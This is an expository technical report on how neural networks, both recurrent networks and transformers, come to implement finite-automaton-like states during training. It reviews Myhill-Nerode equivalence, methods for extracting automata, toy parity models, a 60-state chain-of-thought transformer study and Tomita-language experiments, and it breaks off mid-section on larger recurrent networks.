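# How Automaton-Like Structure Forms in Neural Networks During Training

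## Finite automata, neural networks and the question of formation

A finite automaton is a discrete mathematical model, usually designed by hand, of a machine with a small, fixed memory. It reads a sequence of symbols one at a time and is always in one of finitely many states. Its next state depends only on its current state and the symbol just read. A neural network is a continuous mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Yet some networks trained on sequences end up working like finite automata internally. They sort possible input sequences into a small set of groups and move between the groups by fixed rules.

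Finite automata and neural networks developed together as ideas. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described something close to a finite automaton in 1943, and Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) note in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* that Stephen Kleene and Marvin Minsky formalised automata in 1956 partly as a model of the neural networks of the time. It is therefore not very surprising that a network can act as an automaton, but it is harder to explain how training produces one when nobody has built in the states.

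### The parity machine

Formally, a finite automaton has a finite set of states $Q$, a finite alphabet $\Sigma$ of input symbols, a start state $q_0$, a transition function $\delta$ that gives a next state for each state and symbol, and an output for each state. (Many textbooks replace the outputs with a set of "accepting" states, which comes to the same thing when there are only two outputs.) On an input $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_T$ the machine passes through the states

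$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, x_t).$$

The standard small example is parity, in which a machine reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. It needs only two states, *even* and *odd*. It starts in *even*, switches state on a 1 and stays in the same state on a 0. On the string 1011 it runs as follows.

| Symbol read | State before | State after | Output |
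|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | even | odd | 1 |
| 0 | odd | odd | 1 |
| 1 | odd | even | 0 |
| 1 | even | odd | 1 |

The string has three 1s, so the final output is correct. The machine ends in the same state it would reach after the single symbol 1, or after a million symbols with an odd number of 1s among them. The sequence read so far is the machine's *history*, and the state holds one bit of information about it, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

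### Equivalent histories

The rest can be safely discarded because no later symbols can make it affect the output. Two histories are *equivalent* if they require the same outputs whatever symbols follow. They are not equivalent if they have a distinguishing extension, which is a continuation, possibly empty, for which the required outputs differ.

Parity has exactly two classes of equivalent histories, those with an even number of 1s and those with an odd number. If two histories have the same parity, appending any string to both adds the same number of 1s to each, so their totals still have the same parity and require the same output. An even history and an odd one are not equivalent because they require different outputs even before anything is appended.

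Two histories can require the same output now and still belong to different classes. Suppose the task is to output 1 when the second-to-last symbol is 1. The histories 00 and 01 both require a 0 now, but if a 0 is appended to each, 000 requires a 0 and 010 requires a 1. Malkin (2024), in *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem and Implications*, works through the general case, in which the output depends on the $n$-th symbol from the end and there are $2^n$ classes, one for each possible content of the last $n$ places.

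The classes can serve as the states of a machine for the task, with symbol $a$ leading from the class of history $x$ to the class of $xa$. This rule is unambiguous: if $x$ and $y$ are equivalent, then so are $xa$ and $ya$, because any continuation $z$ of $xa$ corresponds to the continuation $az$ of $x$. No machine for the task can have fewer states. If two inequivalent histories led to the same state, the machine would give both the same answer on every continuation, and for at least one continuation it would be wrong about one of them. This is the Myhill–Nerode theorem, and the machine is the *minimal automaton* for the task, unique up to the names of its states. If there are infinitely many classes, as in checking whether a string has as many 0s as 1s, no finite automaton can perform the task.

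A machine can have more states than a task requires and still be correct. For example, a four-state machine that counts 1s modulo 4 also solves parity, although it distinguishes between input histories that it could treat as the same. Standard procedures reduce such a machine to the minimal one by merging equivalent states. A network may likewise learn a correct automaton with more states than it needs.

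### How a network carries its history

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence in the same order as an automaton. It holds a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h_t$, and updates it with each symbol:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t).$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are functions fixed by the weights, and $y_t$ is the output. In the simplest version, $f$ multiplies the old vector and the new input by two matrices of weights, adds the results and squashes each entry into the range from −1 to 1. The formula has the same form as the automaton's, with $h$ in place of $q$. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) state in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that once the weights are fixed, a recurrent network is an automaton with infinitely many states and no designated outputs. The architecture does not force any two input histories to produce the same vector.

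A toy network with a single hidden number $h$ starts at $h_0 = 0$, updates it with $f(h, x) = |h - x|$, and outputs 1 whenever $h$ is above 0.5. On 1011 the hidden number goes 1, 1, 0, 1. It is always exactly 0 or exactly 1, so the network implements the parity machine. If one weight changes slightly, so that $f(h, x) = |0.9h - x|$, the equivalent histories 1 and 10 give 1 and 0.9, and each further 0 shrinks the number again. The changed network is still correct on every string of up to seven symbols, but on a 1 followed by seven 0s the hidden number drops to about 0.48 and the output is wrong.

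Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, have a fixed stack of layers, and each layer processes all positions in a sequence at once. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from across the sequence, a step called attention, and then transforms the result independently of the other positions. In language models, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The answer at the end of a string can therefore draw directly on every symbol in it, whereas a recurrent network can access earlier symbols only through the vector carried over from the previous step. Liu and colleagues point out that one transformer layer can compute parity for strings up to a given length. Attention counts the 1s in parallel, and the rest of the layer determines whether the count is even or odd, so the layer finds the answer for 1011 without using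 the answer for 101.

However, a transformer that generates text also fits the recurrent formula if its state may grow with the input, as *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) shows. Such a model usually stores the vectors that attention will consult later (its "keys" and "values") and adds to the store with each new symbol. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) writes the step as $(h_t, o_t) = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $h_t$ is the whole store and $o_t$ is the current step's result. But a store that only grows cannot return to an earlier state. For example, the inputs 1 and 100 are equivalent for parity because both contain an odd number of 1s, but they produce stores of different sizes.

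Anyone looking for states in a transformer therefore has to examine something smaller, commonly the activations at the latest position. These activations alone don't determine the next step, because the next position can also attend to all earlier positions. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) say, for much the same reason, that the automaton interpretation applies less clearly to transformers than to recurrent networks.

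### What counts as automaton-like

A network's *hidden representation* of a history is the vector of internal activations it holds after reading that history. In the simplest case, two histories have the same representation exactly when they are equivalent. Transitions must also be consistent, meaning that if two histories are in the same group, appending the same symbol to both must put them in the same group as each other. In a recurrent network, this is guaranteed when the vectors in a group are identical, since $f$ receives identical inputs and returns identical outputs. It is not guaranteed when the vectors are only close, as the spoiled parity network shows.

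Real networks call for some slack. The counter modulo 4 has two states for each class, and it would be perverse to deny that a network implementing it is automaton-like. "Sharing a representation" can loosen too. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues, in *Representing Formal Languages*, ask whether a simple decoding function maps a recurrent network's hidden vectors to the states of the minimal automaton. A great deal hangs on "simple". A network that just stored its whole input would pass with a complicated enough decoder, because the decoder could do the sorting itself. (Where the data source is itself random, the thing to decode may be a probability distribution over states rather than one state.)

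Researchers can also test for states using only a model's behaviour. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines two measures for models that generate sequences. Compression tests whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. Distinction tests whether, after histories that lead to different states, the model allows the continuations that distinguish those states. Both measures use continuations of many symbols, because a model can be highly accurate on the next symbol without having any states. In the paper's example, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and a move is legal unless its column is full. A model that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions.

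### Reading an automaton off a network

An *extracted automaton* is one that an analyst builds from a network's hidden representations and outputs. Extraction methods differ, but most of them follow roughly the procedure that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) describe in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. The analyst runs the network on many strings and records the hidden vector after every symbol, then groups nearby vectors and treats each group as a state. Next, the analyst records which state each symbol leads to from each state, and reduces the resulting machine to its minimal form.

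The grouping requires judgement. If it is too fine, every history becomes its own state and the "automaton" is a tree that lists the input strings. If it is too coarse, it merges states that behave differently. Suppose one true state leads to $S_3$ on a given symbol and another leads to $S_4$. If the analyst merges them, the merged state seems to go sometimes to $S_3$ and sometimes to $S_4$, so the network looks random even though every step is deterministic. Wang and colleagues keep only the most frequent transition in such cases. This makes the extracted automaton deterministic but hides the inconsistency, which may be what the analyst wants to study.

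An extracted automaton also describes the network's behavior only on the strings the analyst tried. For example, splitting the spoiled network's hidden number at 0.5 and testing it on strings of up to seven symbols yields a flawless two-state parity machine.

Some extraction methods use a *merging algorithm*, which the analyst runs on saved vectors, starting with many states and joining similar ones. In this report, a *state merger* is instead an event during training in which the network's representations of two histories come to coincide.

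### Training and the three questions

Training starts from random weights. A loss function $L$ measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on the training examples, and gradient descent changes all the weights $w$ by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and a run may take anywhere from thousands of steps to millions. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the network saved along the way. A *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so runs with different seeds show which features of training recur and which were luck. Large models rarely come with more than one run, which is why *PolyPythias* (2025) is useful: it adds 45 training runs to a public family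 of language models, for ten seeds at each of five sizes.

The training procedure does not specify any states, and an ordinary loss depends only on the network's outputs. There are 2,047 binary strings of ten symbols or fewer. A network that gave each string its own hidden vector and the correct output would fit them as well as a two-state parity machine does. If training still produces the two-state machine, something other than the fit to those strings must explain why.

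*Inference-only analysis*, the study of a trained network as it processes inputs, can identify which automaton the finished network implements without any record of training. The machine-learning researcher Naomi Saphra, who has argued for years that her field neglects training, acknowledges in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* that analysis of a static model can support simple claims, such as that some information is accessible inside it.

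Finding the stages through which an automaton formed requires studying the network's *learning dynamics*, meaning how its weights, representations and behaviour change from step to step. The final checkpoint cannot show these changes, because two networks might implement the same machine even though one began with too few states and split them, while the other began with too many and merged them. Saphra advises repeating the analysis at several intermediate checkpoints. For automata, Merrill and Tsilivis suggest extracting one from each checkpoint and comparing them.

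Observing those stages does not show what caused them. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra distinguishes how a model works from why it works that way, and the second is harder to determine. Suppose the number of distinct states falls at the same checkpoints at which errors on long strings disappear. The mergers may have removed the errors, or both may result from some third change in the weights. Editing the finished network's activations can't distinguish these explanations, because it tests what the network uses now. An experimenter would have to intervene in training, for example by changing the data or the scale of the initial weights, or by preventing representations from merging, and then check over several seeds whether the stages change too.

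## A transformer whose automaton was found only after training

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for an automaton inside a trained transformer and found an unusually clear one, which they describe in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*. They analysed no intermediate checkpoints, so their study is a useful example of how much can be learned by analysing only the trained model.

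### Sixty states and a written record

The model reads a sequence $m_1, \ldots, m_n$ of elements from a 60-element group and must output the running products $q_1, \ldots, q_n$. A *group* is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into a third, so that every combination can be undone. In the easiest of the three groups in the study, combining means adding modulo 60, so the correct output for 17, 50, 8 is 17, 7, 15. The second group pairs the 12 even permutations of four objects (rearrangements made of an even number of swaps) with the numbers modulo 5. The hardest consists of the 60 even permutations of five objects.

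In each case the minimal automaton has 60 states, because each product requires a different output. Each state has 60 possible inputs, which makes 3,600 transitions in total, and 60 of them lead to each state.

The models resembled GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and they used a *chain of thought*, meaning intermediate steps that a model writes out and then reads back as input. After reading the whole input, the model writes $q_1$, reads it back, writes $q_2$, and so on. At step $i$ it needs only the last state it wrote and the current input:

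$$q_i = \delta(q_{i-1}, m_i).$$

Zhang and colleagues compared this set-up with several others. Transformers without a chain of thought became less accurate as sequences got longer. The transformer with a chain of thought learned all three groups, and so did an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps. In a harder test, each training sequence drew its elements from one subset of the group (for addition, the numbers below 30 or those from 30 up), while the test sequences mixed the subsets. The transformer still got everything right. The LSTM failed, which Zhang and colleagues suspect was because its training format was different. The transformer's result rules out shortcuts that depend on which inputs appear together, but other shortcuts might produce the same answers.

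### Finding the neurons

Each transformer layer ends with a small network, usually called an MLP, that works on one position at a time. Its units are the neurons in question here. To find out which parts of the model compute the next state, Zhang and colleagues used *activation patching*, which means replacing activations from one input with those from another to test whether they affect the output. They took one prompt whose correct next state was $q$ and another whose correct next state was $q'$. They ran the model on the first prompt but swapped in the activations of a single MLP or attention head from the second. If that component matters, probability should move from $q$ to $q'$. Their score averages the relative gain of one and the relative loss of the other,

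$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(q') - P(q')}{P(q')} + \frac{P(q) - P^*(q)}{P^*(q)}\right],$$

where $P$ and $P^*$ are the model's probabilities before and after the swap.

For the permutations of five objects, the first layer's MLP at the position of the current input $m_i$ and the last few MLPs at the position of the latest written state had the largest effects at every step. Single attention heads had little effect, but attention was still needed to carry information about $m_i$ to the latest position. When Zhang and colleagues blocked that position from attending to $m_i$, the accuracy of a *probe* for $m_i$ (a small classifier trained to read it from the activations) dropped from above 0.9 to almost zero. The last of the 12 MLPs accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's score.

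They then tried to assign each late neuron to a state. For each of the 3,600 pairs of input and previous state, they multiplied the neuron's activation by the amount its output raises the score of the correct next state. They compared the 60 highest-scoring pairs with the 60 pairs that lead to each state. A neuron counted as belonging to a state if at least 12 of its 60 pairs led to that state, an F1 score of 0.2. They matched 90.0% of the neurons in the last layer to a state, 79.6% in the layer before it and 38.7% in the layer before that. About 15.5% of last-layer neurons matched a state perfectly.

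Zhang and colleagues compare their threshold with 0.017 (one pair in 60), the score for a random choice of pairs. That baseline seems wrong because the multiplication already uses the true transition rules, giving all 60 pairs that lead to a state the same second factor. A neuron that was equally active on every pair but whose output favoured one state would score a perfect match. The classification is therefore better evidence of which state a neuron promotes than of when the neuron is active.

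### Compression and distinction

Their other two measures look at activity directly. Take two prompts that lead to the same state, and let $N$ and $N'$ be the sets of neurons active on each. Then

$$\text{compression} = \frac{|N \cap N'|}{|N \cup N'|}.$$

For two prompts that lead to different states, *distinction* is 1 minus the same ratio. Suppose the task is addition modulo 60, and the prompt "10, 5" activates neurons {3, 8, 21, 40} while "7, 8" activates {3, 8, 21, 55}. Both prompts sum to 15, and they share three of the five neurons that either activates, so compression is 0.6. If "10, 6", which sums to 16, activates {5, 8, 30, 62}, it shares one of seven neurons with "10, 5", so distinction is about 0.86.

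A model needs to score well on both compression and distinction. One that activated the same neurons on every prompt would have perfect compression and no distinction, and one that used a separate set for every prompt would have the reverse. Zhang and colleagues found averages close to 1 on both measures at every step. They found similar structure for the other two groups and in a larger GPT-2.

The names of the measures come from Vafa and colleagues, who applied theirs to a model's outputs over many future symbols. Their concern about judging a model by its next symbol alone applies less here, because the next symbol is the name of the state. Any model that predicts it correctly must separate the 60 states somewhere before its output, and the last layer is where we would most expect to find them separated.

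At a typical step, about 80% of the most active last-layer neurons belonged to the correct state, but these were only about 25% of that state's neurons. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that different steps use different neurons. The near-perfect compression score compares prompts at the same step, so it doesn't show that the model represents a product of 15 the same way at step 3 and step 12. An automaton would use the same state at both, since it doesn't count its steps.

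### Longer sequences and wrong states

A finite automaton can also process sequences of any length. Zhang and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 20 elements and tested them on longer ones, counting a sequence as correct only if every state was right.

| Sequence length | Transformer with chain of thought | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 21 | 0.983 | 1 |
| 22 | 0.868 | 1 |
| 23 | 0.527 | 1 |
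| 24 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.088 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 |

The transformer's automaton breaks down on sequences only a few symbols longer than the longest training sequence. Much of the difficulty is presumably in finding the right input, because at step 23 the model has to pick out $m_{23}$ from the sequence, which it never had to do in training. The match between the active neurons and the correct state also falls sharply beyond the trained range.

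Zhang and colleagues put wrong states into the model's chain of thought. When the wrong state came early, the model's next prediction was still almost always right, but when it was the most recent state, accuracy fell to 0.017. An automaton should behave roughly this way. In a group, applying the same input to two different states always gives two different results, so a correct transition from a wrong state always gives a wrong answer. The result also shows that the text holds the state and the network supplies the transition function.

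Training on data that contained such errors raised the accuracy from 0.017 to 0.896. The new model apparently recovers the true state from the position just before the false one, where its activations still encode the state it should have output. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the last layer from attending to that position, the score of a probe for the correct next state fell from above 0.9 to nearly zero. The same block made little difference in a model trained without errors, so the change in training data produced a different mechanism for tracking the same 60 states.

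That is the closest the study comes to examining formation, and it compares only two endpoints. It doesn't show whether the recovery mechanism grew alongside the ordinary one or replaced something else, or how long either took to appear. The study does show that, within the trained lengths, the late layers of the finished model compute the transition table. The patching gives causal evidence for those layers but not for individual sets of neurons, because Zhang and colleagues swapped whole MLPs. They use "learnability" to mean whether training ends in a working automaton.

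In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) analyse mathematically how gradient descent trains transformers on synthetic state-tracking tasks. They prove that the algebraic structure of the task governs how well the learned reasoning extends to longer problems.

### Three ways to build a parity machine

This limitation applies to any analysis of only the finished model. A training run produces a sequence of weights $w_0, w_1, \ldots, w_T$, and every measurement on the finished model is a function $F(w_T)$ of the last entry and the analyst's chosen test inputs. This includes activation patching, which changes the activations but not $w_T$. If two runs end at the same $w_T$, every such function gives the same value for both, however different the runs were. An analyst who reports only an extracted automaton loses even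 more information about the run, since many different weights implement the same automaton.

The parity network with one hidden number makes this concrete. Give it two adjustable weights, $a$ and $b$, and the update

$$f(h, x) = |ah - bx|,$$

with the same start at 0 and the same output threshold of 0.5 as before. At $a = b = 1$ it is the perfect parity machine, and at $a = 0.9$, $b = 1$ it is the spoiled one. The histories that follow are invented, and no gradient produced them.

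Suppose first that $b$ stays at 1 while $a$ rises from 0.9 to 1. At the start, the 15 strings of up to three symbols give eight distinct hidden values. Strings with an odd number of 1s give 1, 0.91, 0.9 or 0.81, and the others give 0, 0.09, 0.1 or 0.19. As $a$ approaches 1, the values in each group converge, until the eight states have merged into two.

Now let $a$ stay at 1 while $b$ rises from 0. At $b = 0$ every string gives 0, so there is only one state. At $b = 0.2$ the odd strings give 0.2 and the even ones still give 0, so the state has split in two, although the output is still 0 for every string. The output becomes correct once $b$ passes 0.5, and at $b = 1$ the network has the same weights as the one that merging produced.

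The network needs a squashing function for two stable states to appear at once. Suppose a 0 sends $h$ to $\tanh(wh)$ and a 1 sends it to $-\tanh(wh)$, starting from $h = -0.5$, with a positive $h$ meaning that the number of 1s so far is odd. At $w = 0.8$, every symbol shrinks the magnitude of $h$. After 20 symbols, $h$ is within 0.01 of zero for any string, so it barely differs between inputs. When $w$ passes 1, two resting values appear, one on each side of zero. At $w = 1.5$, they are about 0.86 and −0.86, and a 0 keeps $h$ close to its current resting value while a 1 sends it to the other.

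Extracting an automaton from any of these finished networks would give the same two-state machine, but their training histories would matter if training stopped early. Stopping the merging run at $a = 0.9$ would leave the spoiled network, which fails on some long strings, while stopping the splitting run at $b = 0.4$ would leave a network that outputs 0 for every string. Van Rossem and Saxe observed merging in recurrent networks, so at least that process is not just hypothetical.

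Real weights do keep some traces of their past. Language models retain recent training text better than older text, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this to test whether one model derives from another, by checking whether the second model gives higher probability to examples that came later in the first model's training run. The paper tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of public language models with between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the correlation between probability and training order was so strong that chance would produce it at most about once in 100 million tries. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a model's activations also encode how recently it learned something.

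So we may be able to rule out some training histories from the final weights. But the test by Kuditipudi and colleagues requires the ordered training data, and both results concern when a model saw a piece of text. Neither recovers the model's representations at that time, which we would need to tell merging from splitting.

### Leftovers from earlier in training

Without the training history, an analyst can also misread the finished network. In her essay for The Gradient, Saphra argues this by analogy with evolution. Some features of a trained network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because they were useful only early in training. Others may be side effects that never had a use, or may exist only because something else formed first. An analyst who sees only the end result can easily invent a purpose for any of them.

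Saphra's example in Quanta Magazine comes from image classifiers, where some neurons respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. She says that a network performs better if you prevent these neurons from developing during training, even though they look essential.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked class-selective neurons through the training of ResNet-50, a standard image network. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and fell back over the next few. They then added a strong penalty on selectivity in those layers. A penalty applied from the start lowered accuracy throughout training, but one that began after the first epoch or later made almost no difference. When they removed the early penalty after a few epochs, the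 network recovered, but took more than 20 further epochs to do so.

These neurons look like scaffolding. Disabling them in the finished network would show that it hardly needs them, but not that training did. "Vestigial" fairly describes them at the end of training, but Ranadive and colleagues don't support the idea that networks would be better off if they had never had them. They also leave open how the early selectivity helps.

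An automaton could contain leftovers of the same kind. About 10% of the last-layer neurons in the model that Zhang and colleagues studied matched no state. They might be remnants of an earlier method, or working parts that the classification missed. Likewise, a parity network with four states might have stopped partway through merging them, or might have learned to count modulo 4 from the beginning.

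Saphra faced a similar ambiguity in her own research. Her co-authors had found that text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. Some runs seemed to have become trapped in a worse solution, but the worse cluster might have been an earlier stage that slower runs had yet to leave. The final models were not enough to tell which explanation was right. Checkpoints settled the question by showing that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others moved to the better cluster.

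### How much the history is needed

Inference-only work still has value. Saphra accepts that a static model can support some simple claims, and the main finding about the 60-state transformer is that kind of claim. People likewise knew that eyes see long before they knew how eyes evolved. She also writes in her essay that causal claims require interventions, and that even claims based on watching a network train may need experiments to confirm them.

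In the 2026 essay *How a model got its weights*, Trott thinks the final checkpoint tells us "little to nothing" about how a model arrived at its weights, but also that studying development does not solve every problem. Trott and a co-author had looked at how small language models separate the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Certain attention heads began attending to the informative word at about the same time as the model became able to separate the senses. The timing alone did not show that the heads were responsible, so the two researchers disabled them at every checkpoint. This hurt performance more than disabling random heads did, though only once the ability had appeared, and it never removed the ability entirely. The experiment also doesn't explain why the heads formed.

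Trott's essay draws on *Position* (2026), a position paper that Saphra co-wrote with Biderman, Khan and colleagues. They object to the habit of treating a model as a fixed object and patching its faults after training. They regard a model as a snapshot of a process, and would rather ask why it developed a behaviour than why it gave a particular output for a given input. They argue that an account of the training process applies to every model the process produces, rather than to one set of weights.

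They propose three abilities as signs of progress: predicting a property before a run has finished, redirecting a run that is going wrong, and designing a procedure that reliably produces a desired property. They add that these are only signs, because someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without understanding it. By this standard, the training on false states that raised accuracy to 0.896 is a small example of design. Zhang and colleagues could describe the failure beyond length 20 but did not know how to remove it through training.

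Biderman and colleagues also complain that most circuit studies look at a single model, often at a single checkpoint. They cite evidence that a mechanism can persist across checkpoints and model sizes even as different neurons come to carry it out. If so, a list of which neurons represent which of the 60 states is probably specific to one run, while the claim that late neurons sort prompts by their next state is more likely to hold generally.

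They respond to the objection that training is too complex and random for theory by arguing that scaling laws already predict a model's final loss from its size and the amount of computation used to train it, and that thermodynamics works well despite randomness. This answer is reasonable but limited, because loss is a single number averaged over a huge amount of data. Being able to predict it doesn't mean we can predict which internal states a network will form, or in what order.

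The finished model may still be the right place to start. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that an explanation that holds at one checkpoint may fail at another. But they also note that researchers usually design measures of a mechanism's progress by studying the completed mechanism, then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Compression and distinction would suit this approach well because they need only a model and some prompts. Anyone who had saved checkpoints of a 60-state transformer could plot both scores over its training.

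Measures built from the final states may miss states that existed only temporarily. In the parity machine's merging history, for example, the network still had eight hidden values for the 15 short strings at $a = 0.9$, but all 15 would already pass a test of whether odd and even strings fall on opposite sides of 0.5.

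## Recurrent networks on small formal languages

Researchers examined the internals of partly trained recurrent networks almost as soon as such networks could learn a grammar. These networks had a handful of hidden units and were trained on *formal languages*, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule. A language is *regular* if some finite automaton accepts every string in it and rejects all others.

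### The first experiments

Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from a small grammar. Each letter occurs in two places in the grammar and has different successors in each, so the current letter alone doesn't determine what can come next. After 60,000 training strings, the network sorted 70,000 random test strings into grammatical and ungrammatical without a mistake. Its hidden vectors formed clusters that matched the states of the grammar, though within each cluster they still grouped by the route taken to the state. But a network with more hidden units than it needed could pass the same tests without forming clear states, and tended to keep irrelevant details of the route.

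Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland also studied how states form during training. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* compares hidden vectors at three points in training on a reduced version of the grammar. Before training, the vectors grouped by the current letter, with small differences that reflected earlier letters. By epoch 100 those differences had almost vanished, and the network made nearly identical predictions after the first S in the grammar and after the second. By epoch 700 it clearly separated the two.

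Their explanation is that the network reads its own previous hidden vector as context. While the vector for each letter keeps changing, what the network learns from context in one epoch contradicts what it learns in the next, and the two cancel out. Once each letter has a stable vector, the network can use it to tell which letter came before. The states in this experiment therefore formed by splitting. However, the training method passed no error signal back through earlier steps, so states might form differently under other methods.

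In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues extracted automata during training from a network with four hidden units that was learning to reject strings with three 0s in a row. They divided each unit's range into equal parts and treated every occupied box in the resulting grid as a state. The number of states started small, grew, and then shrank as the network learned the language. After minimisation it settled at four, the correct number, however finely they divided the range. Before it settled, finer divisions gave more states, so the height of the peak depends as much on the analyst's choice of division as on the network.

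Pollack (1991), in *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers*, saved a parity network's weights at every epoch. The training set had only 13 strings, none longer than five symbols. To test the network on long inputs, Pollack fed it strings of 1s, for which the correct answer flips with every symbol. At epoch 84 the outputs for long strings still converged on a single value. At epoch 85 they began to alternate between two values, and over the next few epochs the gap grew wide enough to separate odd-length strings from even-length ones. This is a *bifurcation*, in which a small change in the weights alters the number or stability of the values a network can settle into. The network had already separated the 13 training strings before the bifurcation, so the training results alone would not have revealed it.

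### Fitting the examples without an automaton

Most later work in this line uses seven regular languages that Masaru Tomita chose in 1982, each over an alphabet of two symbols. The second language contains the strings that repeat 10 any number of times, such as 1010, along with the empty string. An automaton for it needs one state for when the next symbol should be 1, another for when it should be 0, and a third, "dead" state for strings that have already broken the pattern. The sixth language contains the strings in which the number of 1s minus the number of 0s is a multiple of 3. It includes 111 and 10 but not 1101, where the difference is 2. Its automaton has three states, one for each remainder after division by 3. None of them is dead, because any string can be extended to one in the language.

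Tomita also supplied example strings for each language, usually about 20. When Pollack trained networks on these sets, none produced the minimal automaton Tomita had in mind. Some networks seemed to have no finite set of states. Pollack divided the space of hidden vectors into small cubes and counted each occupied cube as one state. For the seventh language, the count kept growing as the cubes shrank.

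Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, turned this observation into a test. Their networks had 17 adjustable numbers and two hidden units, so every hidden vector was a point in a square. They laid a grid over the square and divided it into two regions, the points the network accepts and the points it rejects. They then split any region whose points moved to different regions on the same symbol, and repeated this until no region needed splitting. The procedure always stops on a finite grid, so they compared the results from a coarse grid and a fine one. The network is probably acting as a finite automaton if both grids give the same number of regions, and probably isn't if the fine grid gives far more.

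| Tomita language | Epochs of training | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 600 | 341 | 881 |
| 3 | 400 | 272 | 808 |
| 4 | 200 | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| 4 | 400 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 800 | 21 | 7 |
| 6 | 200 | 7,123 | 39,200 |
| 6 | 600 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 600 | 264 | 806 |

Every network in the table classified all its training strings correctly, but at that point five of the seven had apparently learned a language that no finite automaton recognises. Two of these became regular with more training, while the networks for languages 2, 3 and 7 were still non-regular after 10,000 epochs. For language 4, Blair and Pollack traced the switch to between epochs 371 and 372, when the weights moved by a total distance of 0.004 and the largest automaton on the fine grid dropped from 2,564 states to 4.

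The simplest language for an automaton may thus not be the simplest for a small network to fit. Blair and Pollack suspected that fuller training sets might lead networks to learn regular languages, and an earlier experiment supports this. In *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, Watrous and Kuhn trained networks from five seeds on Tomita's examples for language 4. The networks correctly classified between 21% and 61% of all strings of up to ten symbols. With the same five seeds and a random tenth of those strings as training data, about 200 strings instead of 20, they correctly classified between 92% and 100%.

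### How an extracted automaton can misdescribe its network

An extraction method that divides the hidden space into finitely many regions will return a finite automaton whether or not the network is one. The automaton can be more accurate than the network. Watrous and Kuhn's network for Tomita's first language, which contains only strings of 1s, made no mistakes on strings of up to 15 symbols. On a string of 100 1s, however, its hidden units began to oscillate after about the 30th symbol, and it gave the wrong answer. The automaton they extracted from it was correct for strings of any length. Giles and colleagues likewise extracted a perfect ten-state automaton from networks that each misclassified a few strings. They counted this as an advantage, and it is one for discovering the grammar, but someone studying the network cannot see its errors in the automaton.

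In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen gives a deeper reason for the mismatch. Nearby vectors can lead to different outputs later, as in the spoiled parity network, and in some networks they also move rapidly apart. Kolen started a network with three hidden units from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. All of them gave the same output at first. By the seventh step they lay on both sides of the output threshold, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the whole region the network could reach. An analyst who treats the ball as one state will see it lead to several states on the same input. A smaller ball would only delay the problem, since its points would also separate exponentially.

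Not every recurrent network is this sensitive. If a network's update pulls nearby vectors together, a fine enough division will reveal real states. But the analyst has to establish which kind of network it is, and a network can change from one kind to the other during training, as the one trained on language 4 did. An automaton extracted from that network at epoch 371 might have classified the training strings perfectly without any sign that the network was about to change.

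An extraction can also lose distinctions between states. Michalenko and colleagues found that their simple decoding function recovered "superstates", small groups of states of the minimal automaton, rather than the individual states. A network's hidden vectors may therefore contain some of the information it needs for its task in a form that a simple decoder doesn't recover.

### Merging the states of a prefix tree

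Merrill and Tsilivis returned to the Tomita languages with much larger networks and far more data. Each network had 100 hidden units and the simplest kind of update, with tanh as the squashing function:

$$h_{i+1} = \tanh(Uh_i + Vx_{i+1}),$$

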